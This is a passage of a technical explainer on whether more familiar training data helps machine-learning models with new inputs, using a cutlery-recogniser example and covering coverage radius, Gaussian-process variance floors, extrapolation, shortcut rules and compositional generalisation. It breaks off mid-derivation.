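# Does more training data from familiar regions help a model with new situations?

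## What "covered" and "new" mean for a trained model

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a trained model's ability to respond correctly to inputs that were not in its training data. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure feeds it examples, such as photographs paired with correct labels, and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the labels. The developers already have labels for those photographs, so the model is useful only for later ones. More training examples usually improve the outputs for later photographs, but researchers mostly measure that improvement on test inputs from the same source as the training inputs.

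Suppose developers train a model to recognise cutlery using five thousand photographs of steel table forks, most with four tines and some with three or five, along with similar numbers of knives and spoons. The model then labels a photograph of a two-pronged wooden fork as a spoon. The developers could collect ten thousand more photographs of steel table forks, or they could look for a few dozen of unusual forks. A common claim is that the ten thousand would do little to help the model recognise the wooden fork. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "little" means and on what makes the wooden fork new.

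### Where examples come from and where they lie

The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. For the fork photographs, this means which kitchens the photographers visit and how often each sort of fork turns up in them. The distribution's density at a given input measures how often the process produces inputs like that one. Its support is the set of all inputs the process could produce. If one fork photograph in ten thousand shows a wooden fork, wooden forks lie within the support at very low density, and a set of five thousand photographs has about a 60% chance of containing none. The support is therefore a poor guide to which examples the model was trained on, and describing those examples requires a second concept.

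A covered region is a part of the space of possible inputs in which every input has a training example close to it, by some stated measure of distance. The coverage radius puts a number on this. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, study it under the name "fill distance". For a pool D of inputs of interest and a set L of training inputs, it is

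$$h(L, D) = \max_{x \in D} \; \min_{x_j \in L} \; \lVert x - x_j \rVert_2$$

The coverage radius is the largest distance from any input x in the pool to its nearest training example. The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, and a different measure would give a different radius.

Suppose the inputs of interest are all lengths from 0 to 10 centimetres, and the training examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The input farthest from any example is 10, which is 7 centimetres from the nearest one, so the radius is 7. Adding a thousand examples between 0 and 3 doesn't change the radius, but adding one at 10 halves it to 3.5.

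This arithmetic about the radius does not by itself establish the claim about forks. Climaco and Garcke prove that the largest expected error in the pool stays below a bound that rises in proportion to the radius. The proof assumes that nearby inputs have similar labels on average, that the error varies smoothly from one input to the next, and that the error on the training examples is bounded. The result concerns only the worst case, and they also give examples in which a smaller radius hardly lowers the average error compared with choosing the training set at random. The error can also fall while the bound stays the same, so extra familiar examples may still improve the model even though they don't improve the guarantee.

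Diversity is the number of distinct kinds of input in a dataset, not the number of examples. A thousand photographs of one fork make a large dataset with almost no diversity. Diversity overlaps with coverage but is not the same, because adding ten more patterns of steel fork increases diversity but may not bring the training set any closer to a wooden fork.

The most common terms are in-distribution (ID), for an input from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), for an input from a different one. Both describe where an input came from, though people often use them as if they described whether it lies in a covered region. If a restaurant supplier photographs ordinary steel forks, with three-tined ones twice as common as in the training data, the photographs are OOD even though all of them may lie in covered regions. The rare wooden fork from the original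 kitchens is ID but lies outside every covered region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that an outlier can come from a low-density part of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

### Why an unseen input need not be new

Almost every photograph the recogniser will receive is absent from its training set. Even a second shot of the same fork, taken a moment later, differs from the first in thousands of pixel values. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a new situation just from knowing that it is not in the training set.

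A more serious criterion uses the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. Under this criterion, a model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiment that in datasets with more than about a hundred dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value. The criterion therefore counts nearly every input as new, including those that models handle well, so it cannot distinguish the wooden fork from them.

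Density works better if we measure it in a suitable space. A trained model turns each input into an internal list of numbers, its representation, and distances between these lists are often more informative than distances between pixels. For example, moving a fork slightly across the table changes many pixels but, in a decent recogniser, hardly changes the representation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* describes one such method for models that predict how atoms behave. The method finds the new input's nearest neighbours among the training examples and measures the volume that contains them. A small volume means the neighbourhood is well sampled, and the resulting figure correlates with the models' actual errors.

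Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of novelty in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution (OOD) if at least one attribute is distributed differently than in the training set. It is representationally OOD if its inputs lie outside the region that the training data covers in the representation space. Test data can be new in the statistical sense but still quite familiar in the representational sense. When they withheld all materials with five or more chemical elements from training, 92% of the withheld materials still lay within the region that the training data covered.

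Representational novelty seems the more useful notion for predicting errors, but it is awkward because it depends on the particular model. Two recognisers trained on the same photographs may place the wooden fork at different distances from the steel ones. A representation also tends to drop whatever the training task did not require. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped heavily with the cats', since nothing in the training task had rewarded distinguishing the two animals. Closeness in representation shows how a model will treat an input but does not guarantee that the treatment is correct.

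Developers now often start with a pretrained model, which has already trained on a very large general collection, and train it further on their own examples. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a drop in performance may then reflect the gap between the test data and both collections together. For the cutlery recogniser, the five thousand steel forks may matter less than the earlier collection, which could contain any number of wooden ones.

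Researchers used to train image models on natural photographs and test them on drawings and sketches, which were new to those models. CLIP, a model trained on a web-scale collection of images, does far better on such tests, but collections of that size already contain many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) builds large training sets without the test styles and concludes that models still have difficulty with those styles, and that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

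### Four kinds of new input

New inputs also differ in how they relate to the known ones. The forks illustrate four cases.

- **A gap between known examples.** The training set contains forks with three and with five tines, and the test fork has four.
- **A new combination of known features.** The training set contains two-pronged steel carving forks and four-tined wooden salad forks, and the test fork is two-pronged and wooden.
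- **A value beyond the known range.** The training forks have three to five tines, and the test fork has two, or eight.
- **A wholly new category.** The test object is a whisk, and the recogniser has no label for whisks.

An object can fall into several of these categories at once. For the recogniser trained on steel table forks, the wooden fork's number of prongs is outside the training range, and no training fork was made of wood.

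In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested the first three kinds separately. They used images in which a few factors, such as shape, size, colour and position, vary independently, and trained models to recover those factors from the image. To test gaps, they removed values at intervals from within a factor's range. To test combinations, they might train on small hearts and large squares, then test on large hearts and small squares. To test values beyond the range, they removed everything above a threshold. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. On their most realistic dataset, which shows real objects on a robotic finger, performance dropped sharply on all three kinds, so known examples on both sides of a gap don't guarantee good performance inside it. In simpler computer-drawn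 scenes, the models handled gaps and combinations fairly well but still failed beyond the range.

The errors beyond the range had a pattern. Schott and colleagues compared the distance between the prediction and the training average with the distance between the true value and that average:

$$r = \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{training mean}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{training mean}|}$$

Most ratios fell between 0 and 1, which means the models usually estimated unfamiliar values as closer to the training average than they were. For example, if a model that counts fork tines had a training average of four and output five for an eight-tined fork, its ratio would be 0.25. When only one factor was new, the models' estimates of the other factors stayed mostly accurate, so a model could misjudge an object's size and still locate it.

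Some new combinations are much harder than others. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) trained small models on Sudoku-like puzzles, each with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The training set had 500 combinations of rules, with 2,000 puzzles for each. Some models received a symbolic description of the active rules, some received two solved puzzles, and some received neither. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each kind of model completed without error.

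| What is new | No rule information | Symbolic description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle only | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules that never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, though every pair of its components occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with some pair of components that never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

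The rows do not all come from the same training set, so each result is best compared with the no-information column in its own row. The change from the second row to the third is the most interesting, because the models had trained on every rule individually in both, but in the second row they had generally also trained on the rules together. In the last row, models given a correct description of the rules did worse than models given none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that models which always receive a description never have to infer rules from the grid, so they have no other method to use when the description doesn't help. The models have roughly a million parameters and share a single architecture, so the result may not carry over to large language models, but it does show that having trained on all the parts is too loose a definition of familiarity.

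### Two meanings of "recognise"

Recognising the wooden fork could mean labelling it "fork", or it could mean noticing that it is unlike anything in the training set, which is the task of novelty detection. A recogniser can label the fork correctly without giving any sign that it is unusual, and a separate check can flag it as unusual even when the label is wrong.

In the worst case, a model gives an input the wrong label with high confidence and doesn't flag it. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a cat and dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although an airplane looks like neither.

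Whether a model should answer or flag an input depends on the input. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a cartoon fork replaces a photographed one. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for, so every available answer is wrong and the best it can do is flag the input. Some researchers conclude that models should answer correctly under every covariate shift and that detectors should look only for semantic shifts. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees, arguing that some changes in appearance make the task itself ill-posed. A model should still answer when a photograph of a fork is dim, but it should flag one so blurred that nobody could tell the fork from a spoon, even though the correct label is still "fork". The paper acknowledges that there is no universally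 agreed boundary between the two.

### Three strengths of the claim

People sometimes conflate different versions of the claim that familiar data does little for new situations. Let E(n, m) be a model's error on a fixed set of new inputs after training on n examples from familiar regions and m from the region containing the new inputs. Suppose we then add k more examples.

On the strongest reading of "little", adding familiar data does not help at all, so E(n + k, m) = E(n, m). The learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples, is then flat. Any reliable improvement would refute this claim, and it seems implausible as a universal rule, because more steel forks could teach the recogniser something about shadows or edges that also applies to wooden ones.

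A more moderate version of the claim is that familiar data helps much less per example than data from new regions, so the drop from E(n, m) to E(n + k, m) is much smaller than the drop from E(n, m) to E(n, m + k). Testing this requires two enlarged training sets of the same size, because a single learning curve doesn't show how much the same number of other examples would have helped. The claim also doesn't account for cost. If a photograph of a wooden fork helps fifty times as much as one of a steel fork but costs a hundred times as much, the steel-fork photographs still reduce error more for the same money.

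Finally, adding familiar data might increase the error on new inputs, so that E(n + k, m) is greater than E(n, m) and the learning curve on those inputs rises. Li, Rubungo and colleagues report cases of this among materials outside the covered region, along with cases where more data helped only marginally. The harm needs a separate explanation, because data that merely lacks relevant information would leave the error unchanged.

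All three versions concern correct answers. Each has a counterpart for novelty detection, which replaces E with the rate of missed or false flags and can give a different result. After training on ten thousand more steel forks, a model might still label the wooden fork "spoon" but find it easier to flag as unusual, because it has learned more precisely what an ordinary fork looks like.

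## How far the influence of a training example reaches

Whether training examples of steel forks help a model with a wooden fork depends on how closely the model links its answers for the two. In most models that link is hard to inspect, but in a Gaussian process the user has to specify it in advance. A Gaussian process is a predictor that gives an exact figure for its uncertainty along with each prediction. It treats the unknown value at every place in input space as a random number and assumes that the values at nearby places are correlated. For instance, a temperature reading from one village is a good guide to the temperature in the next village but a poor guide to that in another country. A function called the kernel sets the correlation k between any two places, usually from the distance between them, and so serves as a measure of similarity.

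### The floor under repetition

Suppose that before any measurement the value at every place has mean 0 and variance 1. We want the value at a new place $x^*$, but we can only measure at an old place, whose similarity to $x^*$ is k. We measure there n times, and each measurement includes independent noise with variance σ². Averaging the measurements reduces the noise variance to σ²/n, so the average has a total variance of 1 + σ²/n. Its covariance with the value at $x^*$ is k, because the noise has nothing to do with $x^*$. For Gaussian quantities, learning one of them reduces the variance of the other by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the one we learn. The variance that remains at $x^*$ is therefore

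$$\operatorname{Var}(x^*) = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1 + \sigma^2/n}$$

As n grows, σ²/n shrinks towards zero and the variance falls towards 1 − k². More measurements at the old place cannot take it below that, because even knowing the value there exactly would leave us uncertain about the value at $x^*$, which is only partly correlated with it.

Familiar examples rarely coincide exactly. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) proves that the same expression is an upper limit on the variance when all n measurements lie within a given distance of $x^*$, provided that similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. In that case, k is the similarity at that given distance.

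The table shows how much of the original variance of 1 remains at $x^*$. It assumes a noise variance of 0.25 and the common kernel k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two places.

| Distance to the measured place | One measurement | One hundred measurements | Floor (1 − k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.223 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.633 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

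One measurement at distance 2 from $x^*$ leaves a variance of 0.985, and ninety-nine more at the same place reduce it only to 0.982. If the second measurement is instead taken at distance 0.5, between $x^*$ and the first, the variance falls to 0.369. This reduction is about 170 times that from the ninety-nine extra measurements combined. Repeating a measurement at distance 0.5 helps considerably, because noise accounts for about two-fifths of the variance that remains after one measurement there.

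Strictly speaking, the calculation refutes the claim that familiar data does nothing, since every extra measurement at the old place helps slightly. It supports the more moderate claim that familiar data helps much less per example, by an amount that depends on distance. Lederer and colleagues note that adding data never raises the variance of a Gaussian process. If the kernel is right, this variance equals the expected squared error, so extra data cannot increase that error. If extra data does make a model worse on new inputs, some assumption of the calculation must be wrong for that model.

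The floor of 0.982 also depends on all the familiar measurements being at one place. If we could measure without limit at two familiar places, at distances 2 and 2.5 from $x^*$ and on the same side of it, the floor would drop to 0.956, because we would also learn the slope between them. We can therefore learn more about the surroundings from a broad familiar region than from a single point. Under this kernel, functions are so smooth that perfect measurements along any stretch, however short, would in principle determine the function everywhere. Few real problems involve functions that smooth, and noise quickly makes such long-range inferences unreliable.

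### The same link inside a neural network

Nobody writes down a kernel for an ordinary neural network, but training produces something similar. When the training procedure takes a small step to reduce the error on an example $x_i$, it changes the network's adjustable numbers, and this also changes the output for every other input. To a first approximation, the change at $x^*$ is

$$\Delta f(x^*) \approx -\,\eta \; \ell'_i \; \nabla f(x^*) \cdot \nabla f(x_i)$$

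Here η is the size of the step and $\ell'_i$ is the rate at which the error on $x_i$ changes with the output. Each gradient ∇f lists how strongly each adjustable number affects the output for one input. The product of the two gradients acts as the kernel. If the same adjustable numbers affect the outputs for the steel fork and the wooden fork, a step on the steel fork also changes the output for the wooden one. If no adjustable number affects both outputs, the product is zero and the step leaves the output for the wooden fork unchanged.

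The gradients normally change during training, which makes the total effect of many steps hard to calculate. They stay fixed in an idealised case called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimal steps. Such a network behaves as a kernel regression, as *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) explains. Kernel regression makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process with the same kernel, so the reasoning about repeated measurements also applies to the idealised network. The more a real network's gradients change during training, the less well the idealised case describes it.

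### How many examples coverage takes

If distance matters this much, placing examples everywhere would help, but the number needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Two examples are enough to keep every point on a line of length 1 within 0.25 of an example. A simple grid needs 9 examples to do the same for a square with sides of the same length, 64 for a cube, and about 282 million for a ten-dimensional cube.

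Covering a space with random samples also takes exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grows. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that when D examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional space, the distance from a test point to its nearest training example shrinks in proportion to $D^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the factor would have more than 45,000 digits.

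Models do learn from photographs, so the number of pixels must be the wrong dimension to use. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Photographs of forks vary mainly in a limited number of ways, such as camera angle, lighting and the fork's shape. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent ways in which its examples vary. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines it using the slope of a plot of average nearest-neighbour distance against dataset size, with both axes logarithmic.

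Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a related method in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* to estimate the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimates ran from 7 to 13. They then tested whether intrinsic dimension or the number of pixels matters for learning. By limiting the number of free inputs to an image generator, they made pictures of two dog breeds with intrinsic dimensions of at most 16, 32, 64 and 128, all with the same number of pixels. Classifiers needed more examples to reach a given error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. When the researchers instead held the intrinsic dimension fixed and enlarged the pictures, the number of examples needed hardly changed.

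On real datasets the order was broadly the same but less clear-cut, and Pope and colleagues conclude that other properties of the data matter too. They also caution that nobody can be sure a real dataset satisfies the assumptions behind the estimates.

Low intrinsic dimension makes coverage feasible for simple data, but covering rich data still takes a very large number of examples. Halving the distance to the nearest training example takes 128 times as many examples at dimension 7, 67 million times as many at 26, and almost nine trillion times as many at 43. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) measured a dimension of at least 90 in the internal representations of GPT-type language models. They stress that the relevant dimension depends on the task as well as the dataset, since a classifier can ignore any variation that doesn't affect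 the label.

Bahri and colleagues argue that when a problem is smooth and a network fits it with small linear pieces, the error should fall at least as fast as the fourth power of the distance to the nearest training example. Halving that distance would then cut the error to a sixteenth or less. This prediction matched their experiments on artificial problems well, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

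All of this concerns filling in a region that the examples already occupy. Bahri and colleagues assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution over the same surface in input space. If the camera has only photographed steel forks, more photographs make the examples denser on the part of the surface that steel forks occupy. However many are added, the nearest example can get only so close to the wooden fork, just as the nearest example to 10 centimetres stayed at 3 centimetres however many lengths were added between 0 and 3.

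### What fills the gaps

A model still produces an output where it has no data, and that output comes mostly from assumptions built into the learning method. These assumptions are easy to see in the Gaussian process. If the single measurement at distance 2 gave a value of 1, the prediction at $x^*$ is k/(1 + σ²), or about 0.11. At greater distances the prediction approaches 0, the average we assumed at the start.

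Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how plain feedforward ReLU networks behave outside their training data. They proved that the output of a two-layer network approaches a straight line along any straight path away from the origin, with a deviation in slope that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof holds in the neural tangent kernel regime, but the experiments covered ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs just outside the training range accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

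A network that has learned the curve y = x² between −1 and 1 might therefore continue beyond 1 along the tangent, which would give 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. More examples between −1 and 1 would make the slope at the edge more accurate, but the network would still continue in a straight line. In the experiments, the networks failed this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

If the true function is linear, however, the built-in assumption is correct, so the network can be right arbitrarily far from the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the same regime converges to the linear function everywhere, provided that the training distribution extends in every direction from the origin. In principle, 2d carefully chosen examples in d dimensions are enough. When they restricted the training examples to some directions, for instance by holding one coordinate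 constant, the errors outside the data became much larger. The network needed examples in enough directions, and the distance to the nearest example hardly mattered here.

Designers can also build other assumptions into a network. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not. On tasks such as finding shortest paths, networks whose structure contained the right non-linear step predicted well on graphs larger than any in training.

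The results are different for images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by different customers. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best single answer the network could give if it ignored the input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportion of each label in the training set.

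Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and training inputs tend to line up with those directions. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the sum of the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, this sum produced nearly the same output as the best constant answer.

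If the cutlery recogniser were trained on equal numbers of forks, knives and spoons, a complete drift would give each label a probability of one third. Adding ten thousand photographs of steel forks to the original five thousand of each kind would raise the probability of "fork" to 60%. The recogniser would then label the wooden fork correctly, but it would also label a wooden spoon as a fork. If accuracy improved only on new forks, the cause could therefore be the label frequencies rather than anything the recogniser had learned about forks.

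The drift toward the constant has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that inputs altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces followed the pattern when the photographs were blurred, but its estimates rose when they had speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, so an input can be very unfamiliar as a whole and still strongly activate one familiar feature.

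The two findings seem to conflict, because a straight line with any slope eventually moves away from every constant. But they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues scaled inputs up along a line without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images while keeping their overall size within ordinary bounds. A wooden fork is a change of the second kind. In both cases, the unfamiliar input doesn't determine much of the answer.

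### A bound for mixtures of training sources

Developers often combine data from several sources. To study whether more data from those sources helps with another one, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) derive an error bound in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*. The convex hull in their paper is the set of all mixtures of the training sources, such as 30% from one and 70% from another. This differs from the hull of individual inputs, which Balestriero and colleagues showed excludes almost every new input in high dimensions.

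For a target source outside the hull, the bound on the error $R_t$ is

$$R_t \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i R_i \;+\; \delta \;+\; \epsilon \;+\; \lambda$$

The first term is the average error on the training sources, weighted by the mixture closest to the target. Here δ is the distance from the target to that mixture, and ε is the largest distance between any two sources in the hull. Both distances measure how differently the models under consideration can behave on two sources. The last term, λ, measures how much the correct labels differ between the target and the mixture. For a target inside the hull, 2ε replaces δ + ε. The derivation assumes that there are only two possible labels and that each input has a fixed correct label.

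More data from the same sources can reduce the first term but not the other three. Adding such data therefore can't bring the bound below a certain level, much as with the variance of the Gaussian process. But the Gaussian process formula gives the actual variance, whereas the bound is an upper limit on the error, and a model's error may be far below it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the bound that diverse training sources help, since a wider hull is more likely to include the target. That is plausible, but the bound only partly supports it, because adding a very different source can also increase ε.

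In their experiments, the effect of adding training data depended on how much the test images differed from the training images. They trained a small network to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using images that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees, and tested it at rotations between 30 and 150 degrees. As the training set grew, the error fell steadily at test angles close to the training angles, but at angles much further away it both rose and fell, and remained relatively high. Training on sharp and slightly blurred images and testing on heavily blurred ones gave the same pattern.

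In other cases the extra data helped. When the network trained on photographs from one collection and was tested on photographs of the same kinds of object from another, the error fell consistently. With handwritten digits, training on upright ones and ones rotated by 30 degrees lowered the error at every angle tested up to 60 degrees, although the error levelled off at a higher value for the more distant angles.

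The bound is consistent with the falling and flat curves but doesn't explain a rising one, because the sum cannot increase when the first term falls and the others stay the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, meaning that the network learned details specific to the training angles or blur levels. If so, the extra images changed how the network treated images unlike them, which neither the bound nor the Gaussian process calculation allows for.

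### When the similarity itself changes

The Gaussian process calculation fixes the kernel before any data arrive. This is its weakest point as an account of neural networks, whose representations develop during training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network's features stay almost unchanged during training, with its own experiments, where they gradually align with the data.

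If training on more steel forks changed the representation so that the wooden fork lay at distance 1 from them instead of 2, the floor would fall from 0.982 to 0.632 with no new examples from the unfamiliar region. If the same training moved the wooden fork out to distance 3, the steel forks would become almost useless for it. Whether familiar data helps with new inputs therefore depends partly on whether training on it moves them closer or farther away, which the formula does not predict.

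*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Similarity was measured as in the gradient formula above, where two inputs are close if the same adjustable numbers affect both outputs. After training, the digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Even the 7s, which look rather like the 1s in the training set, did not form their own cluster. The training task did not require the network to separate the digits 5 to 9, so the result resembles the overlap of dogs with cats in the classifier that had no label for dogs. It is weaker evidence about a wooden fork, which belongs to a class the recogniser already has.

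Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their network on ImageNet pictures before training it on the upright and rotated birds and cats. With few bird and cat images, the error at unfamiliar rotations was much lower than without pre-training. The advantage shrank as they added more of those images, and at 135 degrees the error rose again, though it stayed below that of the network without pre-training. The ImageNet pictures were a much broader collection than the birds and cats, so the early gain is evidence that broad data can improve the similarity measure. It doesn't show that adding more images of the kind already in the training set would do so, although larger training sets can also improve a network's features.

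## Why more of the same data cannot separate two rules that agree on it

A model can also misclassify an input quite close to its training examples because it has learned the wrong rule from them. Suppose, ignoring the knives, that every fork in the cutlery recogniser's training set is steel and every spoon is wooden. Two rules then fit every photograph. The recogniser could judge by shape, labelling anything with prongs a fork, or by colour, labelling anything grey a fork and anything brown a spoon. The rules give different answers only for objects such as the wooden fork, which a recogniser judging by colour would label a spoon.

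A shortcut is a rule that relies on a coincidental pattern in the training data, so it fits those data but fails where the pattern no longer holds. Judging cutlery by colour is a shortcut, because other kitchens may well have wooden forks and steel spoons.

### What one example does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each training example on the odds between the two rules. We multiply the current odds by the probability of the example's label under one rule, divided by its probability under the other:

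$$\frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{shape})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{colour})}$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ its label. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and the people who label the photographs make a mistake 5% of the time. If a photograph shows a steel fork, the label "fork" has probability 0.95 under both rules, so the ratio is 1. If someone mislabels it "spoon", that label has probability 0.05 under both rules, and the ratio is still 1. A thousand more photographs of steel forks would each multiply the odds by 1, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1.

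A wooden fork is labelled "fork" with probability 0.95 if shape is the right rule and 0.05 if colour is. One such photograph shifts the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of shape, and a second shifts them to 361 to 1. A mislabelled wooden fork divides the odds by 19, so after three wooden forks, one of them mislabelled, the odds are 19 to 1.

If a learner starts out favouring colour by 1,000 to 1, one wooden fork still leaves colour ahead by about 53 to 1, and it takes three to put shape ahead, by about 7 to 1. Without any wooden forks, the initial preference determines which rule the learner favours. Neural networks tend to learn whichever rule is simpler for them, which may not be the one their designers intended.

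Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a choice of this kind using reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by making actions that lead to reward more likely. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line lay on the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes contained no evidence for colour over shape, so the preference came from the learning method. It is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

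One distinguishing example may help much less in practice than 19 to 1 suggests, because the calculation makes two favourable assumptions. It assumes that labelling mistakes are independent, but someone who mistakes one wooden fork for a spoon will probably do the same with the next. It also allows only two rules, but a large network can represent many others, including "judge by colour, except in this one photograph", which fits a single wooden fork perfectly.

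### Training on part of a grid

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled how strongly two attributes, such as shape and colour, were associated in the training images. Each attribute has n possible values, so the combinations form an n × n grid of cells. The training images come from k cells for each value, and the test images come from the remaining n(n − k) cells. Images from the same cell still vary in other ways, such as position or rotation.

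They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, from scratch to name both attributes. They also helped it, for instance by keeping the version from the training run that scored best on the test images. Developers who can't use the test images this way would probably get lower accuracies.

When k is 1, each shape occurs in only one colour, so judging by shape and judging by colour agree on every training image. Uselis and colleagues tested whether more images would help in this setting, with three values per attribute. They used 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images for coloured digits and computer-drawn 3D objects, and up to 120,000 for two collections of simpler drawings. After a fourfold increase, accuracy on the unseen combinations was still 60–80% below accuracy on the familiar ones. They describe the benefit of the extra images as limited, so more familiar data may help a little even here.

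The claim is easiest to support when the two rules agree on every training example. With photographs of real objects, however, Uselis and colleagues found no benefit from more images of the same combinations even with k = 2, where each shape occurs in two of the three colours. Colour alone then no longer determines shape, but it still rules out one shape, so for any given colour the network only has to tell two shapes apart. A feature that separates those two may not identify the third.

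In the computer-made collections, networks trained with n = 3 and k = 2 were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy dropped by about 78% for naming digits but only 3% for naming the orientation of drawn shapes. In every collection, accuracy dropped fairly little for at least one attribute. This would make sense if the networks relied on whichever attribute was easier to read and used it to guess the other.

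Training on more combinations helped a great deal. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training images, the network was right on 66.0% of unseen combinations when each digit came in four colours, and on 95.1% when each came in eight. Because the number of images was equal, this is close to the comparison needed to test the moderate version of the claim, although the second network also had fewer unseen combinations to handle. More values per attribute also helped with k fixed, even though the training set then covered a smaller share of the grid.

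Uselis and colleagues then examined the networks' representations and found three phases as the share of combinations in training grew. The boundaries they give between the phases are approximate.

| Share of combinations in training | What the representation contains | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Features that do not reliably identify either attribute | Near chance |
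| From 10–25% up to about 75% | Features that identify both attributes, in no simple arrangement | 60–80% |
| Over about 75% | One part for each attribute, which add together | Over 90% on most collections |

In the middle phase, the network's representation already contains the information needed to identify both attributes. A simple classifier trained on this representation, using images from every cell, identifies both almost perfectly. The network's own final layer uses the same representation but was trained only on the familiar cells, and it misclassifies images from the other cells.

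### When two combinations per value are enough

Additive representations are useful because they let a network work out combinations it never trained on. If the representation of an object is the sum of a list of numbers for its shape and another for its material, then

$$\text{wooden fork} = \text{steel fork} + \text{wooden spoon} - \text{steel spoon}$$

Three cells of this small grid determine the fourth. Steel forks and wooden spoons alone would not be enough, because we could not tell from their sums how much comes from the shape and how much from the material. More photographs of them would make the two sums more precise but would not separate shape from material.

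Uselis and colleagues prove that with additive representations, two combinations per value are enough for a grid of any size. Their training cells form a closed chain: shape 1 comes in colours 1 and 2, shape 2 in colours 2 and 3, and so on until the last shape comes in the last colour and colour 1. For each cell, take the average representation and subtract the average over all the training images. What remains is

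$$m_{ij} = u_i + v_j$$

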